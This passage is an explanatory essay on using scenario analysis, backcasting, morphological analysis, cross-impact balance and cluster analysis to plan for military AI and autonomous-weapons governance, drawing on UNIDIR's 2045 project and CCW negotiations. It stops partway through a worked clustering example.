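# Scenario analysis and backcasting for the future of military AI and its governance

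## What these methods do and what is being decided about military AI

Scenario analysis and backcasting are two methods of planning for an uncertain future. Scenario analysis describes several different, internally consistent futures so that planners can prepare for more than one. Backcasting starts from one described future and works back to the steps, decisions and dates that would lead to it. Energy analysts developed backcasting in the 1970s and 1980s. Both methods are useful for military AI, meaning artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and striking targets. Armed forces are adopting it quickly, and governments disagree about which rules, if any, should limit it.

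### One question put three ways

Much of that disagreement concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. A defence ministry might want to know whether a binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons will be in force on 1 January 2031.

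A forecast gives the probability of an outcome. For example, a forecaster might give a 15 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a particular protocol will exist by a given date. The forecast is narrow, and anyone can check on that date whether the protocol exists. But judging whether 15 per cent was a good estimate takes a long run of forecasts by the same person or method, because one result reveals little.

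A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it or giving it a probability. In one invented example, it is 2031, the CCW talks have ended in a voluntary text, most European armies require an officer to approve each strike, two large powers do not, and smaller states buy autonomous drones from whichever supplier delivers first. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If each of these four details independently had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. The detail is still useful because it lets a planner ask what the ministry would regret having bought, signed or refused to sign if that future came about.

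A backcast works backwards from a given future to find a route to it. Here the ministry assumes that the protocol is in force on 1 January 2031. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have notified their consent, so the twentieth notification has to arrive by 1 July 2030. The current round of drafting runs to the end of 2028, which leaves about eighteen months for twenty governments to complete their approval procedures. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, took about two and a half years after its adoption in November 2003 to receive twenty notifications. Meeting the target date therefore requires either an earlier text or unusually quick approvals, and states must first agree that the text will bind them. The exercise does not change the 15 per cent figure, but it identifies a deadline that the figure alone does not show.

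### Why planners use scenarios here

Forecasters do best where similar events have happened many times, but there are few weapons treaties to learn from. Diplomats most often cite two as models, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Both cover objects that an inspector can count, whereas a drone's autonomy may depend on a software setting.

A second difficulty is secrecy, which obscures even how widely autonomous weapons are used today. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that they cause casualties in Ukraine daily. Activists cited in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) are more cautious, saying that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones,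 but not on a wide scale. The accounts probably differ partly because they define these weapons differently. Still, a forecaster who cannot establish how many such weapons exist today has a poor basis for a numerical forecast for 2031. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a similar difficulty with human control in general. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he says it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

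A state that expects its rival to field autonomous weapons has less reason to renounce them, and its refusal gives the rival less reason to do so. Small changes in these expectations can therefore lead to very different outcomes, which a forecast of only the most likely path would miss. States can also change position quickly. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, but voted against the successors to both in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the reversal on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration in Washington, along with rising geopolitical tension and objections to the text.

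Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Experts who start drafting rules in 2027 will be writing them for equipment that armed forces will use in the 2030s, and some of that equipment does not exist yet.

Forecasts are still useful for specific questions, such as whether the CCW will adopt a binding protocol by the end of 2028. Scenarios suit the wider question of what armed forces, suppliers and governments would do in either case. Officials already use scenarios on a small scale. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes five regional consultations in 2025 at which participants worked through a fictional scenario about buying military AI, using it and responding when it fails.

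### What military AI covers

Until recently, diplomats discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. UNIDIR dates the change to late 2024, when the General Assembly recognised a much wider range of uses. Governments that sent their views to the UN secretary-general for his June 2025 report listed intelligence and surveillance, command and control, cyber defence, logistics, training, threat detection and peacekeeping. Bruun and colleagues note that he received 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A similar request about autonomous weapons the year before had drawn responses from 73 states. Most governments seem to have worked out their views on autonomous weapons in much more detail than their views on military AI as a whole.

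American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the US-Israeli airstrikes on Iran from February to April 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. This is the best-documented recent use of military AI, though software that proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon. Such software can leave the officer very little time to deliberate, and participants at the UN meeting Klare describes worried about this and about errors in the software. Some armed forces also use decision-support systems that recommend whole courses of action to commanders. The war in Ukraine is the main example of autonomous weapons in use, though the scale is uncertain, as noted above. Armed groups outside state control also use AI to plan, carry out and supply operations, according to Geiss.

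States disagree about where the narrow category begins. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) gives a working description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Most of the disagreement was over the words "lethal" and "identify". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on "lethal", while most other states feared that the word would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count only if it can identify targets as well as select and engage them, since otherwise the rules might cover guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues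 see states' interests behind these positions, which is persuasive because a narrower description leaves more of a state's arsenal outside the rules. The dispute matters for scenario work because experts asked how common autonomous weapons will be in 2035 may be counting different things.

### The choices open to governments

A binding treaty is the most demanding option. The two-tier version, which has the most support, would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and would regulate the rest. States have not agreed which weapons belong in which tier. A treaty could also cover more than autonomous weapons. Participants at the June 2026 talks in Geneva discussed banning AI from targeting systems altogether. The usual objection to a treaty is that the states whose weapons matter most may not join.

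Voluntary norms commit states to less and can attract more signatures. They include the guiding principles that the CCW experts agreed in 2019, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, and an idea also raised in June, a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They depend on their sponsors' continued interest. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration, even though the text had gained considerable support among like-minded states.

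Confidence-building measures try to reduce surprise and misreading without restricting weapons. In September 2026, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" with China, through which each would warn the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). UNIDIR is working on a more modest measure, a shared lexicon, because governments use words such as "autonomy" and "safety" in different senses. Such measures don't require agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, which is an advantage at the moment.

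A government can also regulate its own forces, by requiring tests before a system enters service or a human decision before it fires. It needs nobody else's consent to adopt such rules and can drop them at any time. States at the 2025 consultations reported progress on national strategies, procurement and legal review. The underlying legal dispute is whether human approval is optional. Most states in the CCW group endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law already implies it, while the United States regards it as useful guidance and not an existing duty.

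The last option is to add no rules. Every state in the CCW group accepts that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Russia considers that law sufficient, but most governments answer that its drafters did not have automated targeting in mind.

A government could back several of these options at once, such as a treaty, a hotline and a domestic testing rule. The harder disagreement is over which should come first. Some of the policymakers whose views Blanchard reports think that a modest agreement uses up the political will for a serious one. Others think a treaty might later build on a declaration or legal guidance. Neither side has much evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, and scenarios are one of the few ways for planners to set out both guesses and work through their consequences.

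### Where the talks stand

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. States agreed to wait until the drafting is over to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

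The final wording was weaker than earlier proposals. In October, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a compromise with fifteen days in each of the two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives both timetables. The conference kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections as well as its argument from existing law. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to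 negotiating one.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted it. The outcome is a real but limited gain over the group's previous mandate. From 2024 to 2026, the experts could only formulate "elements" of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. They finished on 4 September 2026, when they adopted their final report by consensus, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. They can now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided. If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters of a treaty could take the text to the General Assembly, or outside the UN as the campaigners against mines and cluster munitions did.

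The General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions do not bind states. On 1 December 2025 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and another on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States opposed both; China abstained on the first and supported the second. The second resolution led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Just Security expected broad support for such a group but doubted that it would start soon, because many governments wanted to wait for the CCW result. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution on autonomous weapons.

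Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that also include companies and researchers. The first three were in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states at the third summit signed its recommendations. The hosts have never invited Russia. Kenya will hold the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

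### The order of work

A full exercise on these questions starts with factors, which are things that shape the future and could turn out in more than one way, such as the legal force of the CCW text. Analysts list the possible outcomes of each factor and test which combinations could occur together. Usually too many combinations remain to read one by one, so analysts group similar ones using a statistical method called cluster analysis, and each group becomes the basis of a described future, or "world". Some teams cluster experts' answers instead. Analysts then take their own worlds, or those from published exercises, and work backwards from the ones they want to reach or avoid. They look along each route for decisions that are hard to undo, such as depending on a single supplier, and compare how well treaties, pledges and national rules would work in each world. Finally, they check whether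 other experts or other settings of the method would have produced the same worlds.

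## Choosing factors and finding which outcomes fit together

UNIDIR's project on international security in 2045 is a useful example because its researchers published nearly all of their working. *International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2024) describes the lists, rating scales and workshops used to build its five future worlds, so that other teams can reuse the material with different experts. The project covers more than military AI, but a team with a narrower question would follow the same steps.

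### The question, the year and the experts

Which factors are relevant depends on how the question is worded. UNIDIR wanted to know what different states of the world would mean for arms control, disarmament and the UN, so climate, trade and health were relevant as well as weapons. A team interested only in how much control people will keep over strikes could leave out most of the factors other than weapons. It would then describe weapons in more detail but explain less about why states fight.

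UNIDIR chose 2045, the year the UN turns 100. A distant year leaves room for large changes, but experts can rule out very little. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, notes that models of the long-term future often keep a large share of their combinations for this reason. A near year leaves little room for change, because much of the equipment is already in service. For military AI, 2035 is a reasonable compromise. If the CCW experts finish their text in 2028, states will have had several years by then to adopt or ignore it. Armed forces will also be using equipment that is now in development.

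Fifteen core experts took part in most of UNIDIR's steps, and seven more joined for particular tasks. Their expertise covered disarmament, healthcare, emerging technology, economics and climate. UNIDIR chose them for their knowledge and did not try to represent every region. Thirteen of the 22 came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, while only one came from Africa and one from Latin America and the Caribbean. This imbalance would be a weakness in an exercise on military AI, because states that buy autonomous drones may see them quite differently from states that make them.

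Grand-Clément thinks the core group could have grown to 20. She stresses keeping the same people throughout so that the ratings stay comparable across steps. The work took each expert about 28 hours over seven months.

The three members of the project team also belonged to the expert group. They rated everything alongside the other experts and ran the discussions. Ritchey advises against this double role and recommends an outside facilitator with no stake in the subject. He also keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate the discussion. UNIDIR limited the influence of dominant people by making the ratings anonymous before anyone discussed them, but the project team still settled most of the disagreements.

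### From 73 factors to 20

The team collected candidate factors from trend reports, its own brainstorming and a workshop with the experts. The final long list had 73 factors, each worded neutrally ("social cohesion" rather than "low social cohesion") to avoid presupposing an outcome.

Seventy-three factors are far too many to combine, so the experts rated how strongly each one affects each of the others. They used 3 for a strong and direct effect, 2 for a medium effect, 1 for a weak and delayed effect, and 0 for no effect. Conflict between states may affect military spending more than military spending affects conflict, so each pair needs two ratings, which makes 73 × 72 = 5,256 ratings in total.

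For over 2,200 pairs, about two in five, at least one expert gave a 3 and another gave a 0. This count somewhat overstates the disagreement, since a single outlier is enough to produce such a gap. The project team therefore looked for pairs on which the group had split almost evenly between 3 and 0, and found 14. The full group debated these at a workshop on 1 December 2022 and then rated them again anonymously. The project team settled the other wide disagreements itself, sometimes after asking a particular expert.

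Concentrating on the even splits made sense because the team averaged the ratings. If half the experts rate an influence 0 and half rate it 3, the average is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so the table shows a medium effect that none of them believes in. Less even splits cause a milder form of the same problem, and the full group never discussed those.

Software then calculated the indirect influences. For example, if great-power relations strongly affect trade, and trade strongly affects who can buy advanced chips, then great-power relations affect access to chips even if their direct influence is rated 0. The team limited its shortlist candidates to factors that influence the system as a whole, whether or not the system influences them in return.

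Some experts were surprised by how low certain factors ranked, and others found that they had been rating near-duplicates. Energy and health ranked low, which Grand-Clément attributes to the experts' backgrounds and the project's focus on security. The team then merged similar factors, which made room for some lower-ranked ones, and arrived at a list of 31. Fourteen went straight into the final list. Each expert then chose up to seven of the other 17, and the votes filled the last six places. The team therefore used the influence ratings to narrow the list and relied on judgement for the final selection. Grand-Clément suspects that healthcare systems made the final 20 because the experts were working at the end of the COVID-19 pandemic.

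The long list included a factor called "role of humans in conflict", which covered AI, uncrewed systems and teams of people and machines, but it was not among the 20 left after the screen. Grand-Clément does not explain why. Any influence analysis may drop a factor like this, because the method favours causes, and how much control people keep over weapons is mostly a result of other things, such as rules, rivalry and technology. The closest factor on the final list concerns the governance and weaponisation of new technology. It began as a factor about outer space, and the team broadened it after feedback that it was too specific. A team that reuses UNIDIR's material for military AI should put human control back in, however low it scores, because it is the outcome the exercise is about.

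### Writing the projections

A projection is one possible outcome of a factor. UNIDIR's team drafted three to five for each of the 20 factors, and selected experts then refined them. Projections of the same factor had to be mutually exclusive. They had no probabilities attached and described an outcome without its causes or effects. The team wanted imaginative outcomes but no wild cards.

The technology factor has four projections. In one, states agree on no new governance and do not weaponise new technology any further. In another, new governance prevents weaponisation. In the other two, states weaponise new technology, either despite new governance or without it. Weaponisation despite new governance is especially useful to include because people who work on treaties can easily assume that a treaty will work once it is agreed.

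It is hard to make the projections for a factor mutually exclusive. For models of government, UNIDIR has one projection in which most states move towards democracy and another in which states hand power to supranational unions such as the European Union. Both could happen at once, and both do in the narrative of UNIDIR's most optimistic world, but a bundle (a complete combination of projections) can include only one projection for each factor.

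Ten of the 20 factors have four published projections, seven have three and three have five. The number of possible bundles is therefore

4¹⁰ × 3⁷ × 5³ = 1,048,576 × 2,187 × 125 = 286,654,464,000,

or about 287 billion. Someone who read one bundle a second would need about 9,000 years.

The published list gives the same three projections for two factors, "commitment to a rules-based order" and "nature of inter-State relationships". Both run from harmonious relations through underlying tensions to fragmentation. This is probably a printing error, since the narratives of the five worlds treat the rules-based order and relations between states as separate matters. If the experts did rate the same projections twice, two-thirds of the 287 billion bundles would contradict themselves, for example by having relations both harmonious and fragmented, and only about 96 billion would remain. Relations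 between states would also count as two of the 20 factors when software compared bundles, so two futures that differed only in those relations would look twice as far apart as two that differed only in, say, the weaponisation of technology.

Factors that merely overlap cause a weaker form of double counting. UNIDIR's list has separate factors for how states prefer to settle disputes, how intense conflicts are and how common they are, so peace tends to be counted in all three. Ritchey suggests a check for projections within one factor. If experts rate two of them identically against everything else, the two are too similar to distinguish, and the team can merge them.

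### Rating which projections can coexist

Experts can check pairs of projections instead of examining all 287 billion bundles, because any bundle that contains two contradictory projections is faulty. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of bundles. Ritchey calculates that nine factors with four outcomes each give 262,144 bundles but only 576 pairs. UNIDIR's published projections give 2,739 pairs.

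The experts gave each pair of projections a consistency rating for how well the two could hold at the same time. A 5 meant highly consistent, 4 consistent, 3 independent of each other, 2 partially inconsistent and 1 inconsistent. One pair was "multilateral cooperation is preferred" with "multiple spheres of influence". For each pair, the experts were to judge only whether the projections could logically coexist, and to ignore how likely that was. People find it difficult to separate these questions, and can easily give a 2 to a pair that merely seems improbable.

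This time the team used the rating that most experts had given instead of an average, provided that it made sense beside the neighbouring ratings. In Grand-Clément's example, one of eight experts rates a pair 5, five rate it 4 and two rate it 2, so the pair gets a 4. Majorities suit this scale better than averages because an even split between 1 and 5 would average 3, which means that the projections are unrelated. But the result doesn't show that two experts saw a partial contradiction. Ross and Ross (2026) argue more generally, in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, that majorities and forceful individuals shape the agreed ratings in small expert groups, and that few teams record the dissent.

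Grand-Clément counts 190 fields that needed discussion. Twenty factors form exactly 190 pairs, so the figure may refer to pairs of factors rather than single ratings. The workshop on 14 March 2023 covered the 13 blocks of ratings with the widest divergence or the fewest answers. The project team again decided the rest, after further discussion and some targeted re-rating.

The workload probably explains some of the gaps. An expert who filled in every cell of both exercises would have given about 8,000 ratings. Even if all 28 hours had gone to rating and none to workshops, that expert would have had less than 13 seconds per rating. UNIDIR let experts leave a cell blank when they were unsure, which is better than forcing a guess, but it means that some ratings came from only part of the group.

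Software then searched for bundles with high consistency ratings and a good variety of projections, and grouped similar ones into the five clusters that became UNIDIR's worlds. A bundle with a high overall rating can still contain a contradiction. Each bundle of 20 projections contains 190 pairs. If 189 pairs rate 4 and one rates 1, meaning that its two projections flatly contradict each other, the average is still 3.98. A team that uses averages should therefore also reject any bundle that contains a pair rated 1.

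Pairwise ratings can also miss contradictions among three projections. A defence ministry might be able to afford any two of three large programmes but not all three. Each pair would be rated consistent, so only someone who read the whole bundle would notice the problem.

### An invented example for 2035

In an invented example of the procedure, a defence ministry wants to prepare for 2035 and chooses four factors.

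| Factor | Projection 1 | Projection 2 | Projection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Human control | An officer approves each strike | An officer can veto a strike | None after launch |
| B. Rules on autonomous weapons | Binding | Voluntary | None |
| C. Great-power relations | Dialogue | Hostile blocs | |
| D. Main developer | State | Commercial | |

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 bundles. The ministry's experts then decide that practice will follow the rules, so they allow approval of each strike (A1) only with binding rules (B1), a veto (A2) only with voluntary rules (B2), and no control after launch (A3) only with no rules (B3). This leaves three of the nine combinations of A and B, and therefore 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 bundles.

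The experts also exclude binding rules with hostile blocs (B1 with C2), because they don't expect rivals to accept limits that they cannot verify. This removes two bundles, one for each kind of developer. Finally, they exclude the absence of rules with great-power dialogue (B3 with C1), on the ground that powers on speaking terms would agree at least a voluntary text. That removes two more, and eight bundles survive:

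- A1-B1-C1 with D1 or D2: binding rules, approval of each strike and dialogue.
- A2-B2-C1 with D1 or D2: voluntary rules, a veto and dialogue.
- A2-B2-C2 with D1 or D2: voluntary rules, a veto and hostile blocs.
- A3-B3-C2 with D1 or D2: no rules, no control after launch and hostile blocs.

Every one of these exclusions can be challenged. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, during the Cold War, so hostile blocs can agree on binding rules. A government can also require approval of each strike without any treaty. If the experts allowed A1 with voluntary rules and with no rules, keeping their other exclusions, six bundles would return and the total would be 14. The strict version is easy to work with, but A and B always vary together in its eight bundles, so they are effectively one factor and the example has the double-counting problem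 described above.

### Ruling out pairs by morphological analysis

The invented ministry has in effect carried out a general morphological analysis. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised the general form of this method, which lists every combination of outcomes and removes the impossible ones. Ritchey reports in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that the pairwise check typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations. In this example it removes only 78 per cent, partly because the example is so small.

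UNIDIR's consistency rating and morphological analysis both assess whether pairs of outcomes fit together, but don't show which outcome causes the other. In morphological analysis, one impossible pair removes every combination that contains it. Ritchey normally uses three marks, for a good fit, a borderline case and an impossible pair, and warns that finer scales suggest more precision than the experts have. UNIDIR's five-point scale lets software rank combinations, so a slightly inconsistent one can stay in, but someone has to decide how much inconsistency to allow.

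Experts also need to know why they are ruling out a pair. In some pairs, the two outcomes contradict each other by definition, such as "no strikes by autonomous weapons" and "autonomous weapons make most strikes". Other pairs conflict with what the experts know of the world, and both of the ministry's exclusions involving great-power relations are of this kind. Experts may also rule out a pair on normative grounds, because they find it unacceptable. Ritchey permits these exclusions if the team labels them clearly. They are risky in work on military AI, because a team that, on moral grounds, removed every bundle without human control could not examine how to avoid one.

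Overzealous experts can exclude too many combinations of outcomes. Suppose that great-power relations affect the rules, and the rules affect human control. An expert who also marks hostile blocs as incompatible with human approval of each strike has counted the same obstacle twice, and may remove combinations that could occur. Ritchey therefore has experts ask whether two factors constrain each other directly before they rate the pair. He also tells teams to write down the reason for each rating immediately, because they will forget it and clients will ask for it.

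The Norwegian defence study *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2017) describes how a small group of experts classified the external threats to Norway for a defence review in 2007. They used four factors: the type of actor, its goal, its method and its means. These gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs to check. Ruling out a single pair can remove many combinations, because every combination containing that pair is dropped. Only 12 combinations survived, and the group merged them into six classes of scenario, from strategic attack to peacetime military operations.

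One pair the group ruled out was a state taking military control of all of Norway. The group could think of only one candidate, Russia, and judged that it lacked the capacity, given the size of the build-up required and the time NATO would have to respond. Ruling out this pair removed every scenario of full occupation, and also every scenario of regime change, which the group thought would require full occupation. The judgement may well have been right, but it was an estimate of one country's strength at one time, and in the table it looks the same as a logical contradiction. Johansen recommends changing such ratings to see how this affects the result.

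The list of scenario classes also became outdated in other ways. *Scenario classes for force structure planning* (Johansen, 2022) revised it, and the new version from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) has classes for influence operations, economic coercion and economic positioning. An exercise on military AI would probably need revising sooner than this list did.

### Weighing influences by cross-impact balance

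Cross-impact balance analysis applies a stricter test, because two outcomes may be able to coexist even when the other factors' outcomes work strongly against one of them. Experts rate how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each outcome of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. Unlike consistency ratings, these can differ depending on which outcome is affecting the other. To test a combination, the analyst adds up its outcomes' effects on each possible outcome of every factor. The combination is consistent only if, for every factor, the assumed outcome scores at least as high as each alternative.

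*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the sum with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. In one of them, Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her view pushes him towards agreement by 3, while Max's pushes him away from it by 2. Agreement therefore scores +1 for Tom, compared with 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreement. The combination fails because Tom should agree but is indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations pass for all five people.

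The same test would shorten the ministry's list. One example is the bundle A3-B3-C2-D2, which combines no human control, no rules, hostile blocs and commercial developers. In this example, the scores are again invented, and human control has no influence on the rules. Hostile blocs score −3 for their effect on binding rules, +1 for voluntary rules and +2 for no rules. Commercial developers want common standards for their export markets but no treaty, so they score −1 for binding rules, +2 for voluntary rules and −1 for no rules.

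The totals are −4 for binding rules, +3 for voluntary rules and +1 for no rules. Voluntary rules score highest, so the bundle fails, although no pair in it is contradictory. If developers who work for the state have no effect on the rules, "no rules" scores highest under hostile blocs, and the rules in A3-B3-C2-D1 pass. The kind of developer therefore affects the result, although it played no part in the pairwise exclusions. The ministry stays with the simpler method and keeps all eight bundles.

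Cross-impact balance shows planners why the outcomes in a scenario fit together, which a consistency rating cannot. It also takes more work. UNIDIR's projections would need 5,478 directed ratings instead of 2,739. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* proposes reducing this work by first finding the key drivers with an influence analysis, then applying the detailed ratings only to those.

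As a more radical remedy, Ross and Ross had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts argued, settled on 15 factors with three outcomes each, and gave every influence a score and a level of confidence. A computer then varied the low-confidence scores more widely than the others over many runs. Readers can trace each rating through the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, but they can't do this with UNIDIR's published tables. However, five characters played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. For military AI, it would be sensible to run such a panel alongside a human one and look closely at the ratings on which they differ.

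Cross-impact balance, the stricter test, also has a drawback, because it selects futures in which every outcome has the support of the others. The world in 2035 may be in the middle of a change, with old rules still in force after the relations that supported them have gone. Cross-impact balance would tend to drop such a future, while pairwise exclusion would keep it.

### The two-axis matrix

Many planners instead choose two factors that seem both important and uncertain, give each two opposite outcomes, and write one story for each of the four combinations. Johansen associates the use of four scenarios with the "Intuitive Logics" school, which grew out of work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s. A group can produce this two-by-two matrix in an afternoon, and ministers can remember it. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who says four is about as many scenarios as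 decision-makers can handle.

Johansen objects that the approach keeps planners close to visible trends and likely developments, while wars are rare and extreme. That is a fair criticism for defence planning, though his own group's treatment of full occupation shows that a more exhaustive method can lose extreme cases too. A more basic problem is that the writer decides everything apart from the two axes, and can make the other factors seem to fit the story without anyone checking whether they do.

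In the invented example, the choice of axes affects which futures the ministry considers. If it crosses rules (binding or none) with great-power relations (dialogue or hostile blocs), its own exclusions rule out two of the four corners, and voluntary rules do not appear. If it crosses great-power relations with the main developer, all four corners are possible, and each contains two of the eight bundles. But the corner with hostile blocs and commercial developers then includes one future in which an officer can veto a strike and another in which nobody can stop the weapon after launch. If the ministry wrote a single story for that corner, it would have to pick one of these futures, and it might not notice that it had made a choice.

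## Grouping combinations by cluster analysis

The invented ministry has only eight combinations left, few enough to read in a couple of minutes. Larger exercises can leave thousands, many of which differ from one another in only one factor, so analysts have to group them before they can describe any scenarios.

Hierarchical cluster analysis joins the most similar items step by step until all are in one group, so analysts can see the groups at any level. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) counts about 20 versions of the method and places them among the most popular clustering methods. The ministry's eight bundles illustrate the method well because a reader can check every step by hand.

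### Coding the bundles and measuring distance

The analyst first writes each bundle as a row of codes. In the ministry's example, the four digits stand for human control, rules, great-power relations and main developer, in that order. The code 1111, for example, means that an officer approves each strike, binding rules apply, the great powers are in dialogue and states develop most of the systems. The eight bundles are:

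- Binding rules: 1111 and 1112.
- Voluntary rules: 2211, 2212, 2221 and 2222.
- No rules: 3321 and 3322.

The digits are labels, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. What an analyst can do is count the factors on which two bundles differ. This is the simple mismatch distance, also known as the Hamming distance:

d(x, y) = δ(x₁, y₁) + δ(x₂, y₂) + … + δ(xₘ, yₘ)

Here m is the number of factors, and δ is 0 if the two bundles have the same projection for a factor and 1 if they differ. The distance from 1111 is 2 to 2211 and 4, the maximum, to 3322. *Categorical data clustering* (Dinh, Hauchi and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of matching as the most common choice for categorical data.

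The simple count treats every difference as equal, which is a strong assumption. It puts binding rules as far from voluntary rules as from no rules. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) gives the example of colours, where an analyst might want green to be closer to blue than to red. The ministry could likewise place voluntary rules halfway between binding rules and no rules, but it would then have to justify that choice, so it starts with the simple count.

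### Joining the closest groups

Each bundle begins as a group of one. The software finds the two closest groups, joins them, recalculates the distances from the new group to all the others, and repeats until one group remains, which takes seven joins for eight bundles. The result is a tree diagram, or dendrogram, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups when they were joined. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups at that level.

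Recalculating the distances requires a linkage, which is a rule for measuring the distance between two groups that may contain several bundles each. Fernández and Gómez (2008), in *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms*, give formulas for the three simplest rules. For groups X and Y, with nX and nY members:

- Single linkage uses the closest pair: D(X, Y) = min d(x, y).
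- Complete linkage uses the farthest pair: D(X, Y) = max d(x, y).
- Average linkage uses all the pairs: D(X, Y) = Σ d(x, y) ÷ (nX × nY).

In each formula, x is a member of X and y is a member of Y. Single linkage can build long chains because one intermediate bundle can connect two groups that otherwise have little in common. Complete linkage avoids chains but may keep two similar groups apart because of one unusual member. Average linkage is a compromise between the two and a sensible default for bundles.

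Ward linkage is different. It joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread inside groups, which it measures by squared distances from each group's mean. Strauss and von Maltitz (2017), in *Generalising Ward's Method for Use with Manhattan Distances*, give the increase as:

I(X, Y) = [nX × nY ÷ (nX + nY)] × (distance between the means of X and Y)²

This works well for numbers such as budgets or ranges, which have meaningful averages, but not for projections, which don't. If the analyst treats the ministry's codes as numbers, the mean of binding rules (1) and no rules (3) is 2, the code for voluntary rules, although neither bundle contains voluntary rules. The order of the codes also affects the result, even for factors whose projections have no natural order.

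An analyst who still wants Ward linkage can give each projection its own column, with a 1 if the bundle contains it and a 0 if not, which would take ten columns for the ministry. The squared distance between two bundles is then exactly twice the number of mismatches, so the arithmetic is valid, but a group's mean might be "half dialogue, half hostile blocs", which cannot be turned into a coherent story. For non-Euclidean distances, *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) still treats Ward linkage as a usable rule of thumb, though its exact connection with spread is lost. Strauss and von Maltitz replace squared errors with absolute ones, which lets them use the Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences).

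Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common programs use the name "Ward" for procedures that require different inputs. One takes squared distances, while another takes unsquared distances and squares them itself. If a user enters mismatch counts into the second kind, four differences count 16 times as much as one.

### Three groups from eight bundles

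The ministry uses average linkage. The smallest distance between two bundles is 1, and six pairs are that close. The software joins 1111 with 1112, 2211 with 2212, 2221 with 2222, and 3321 with 3322, all at height 1. The two bundles in each of these pairs differ only in the main developer.

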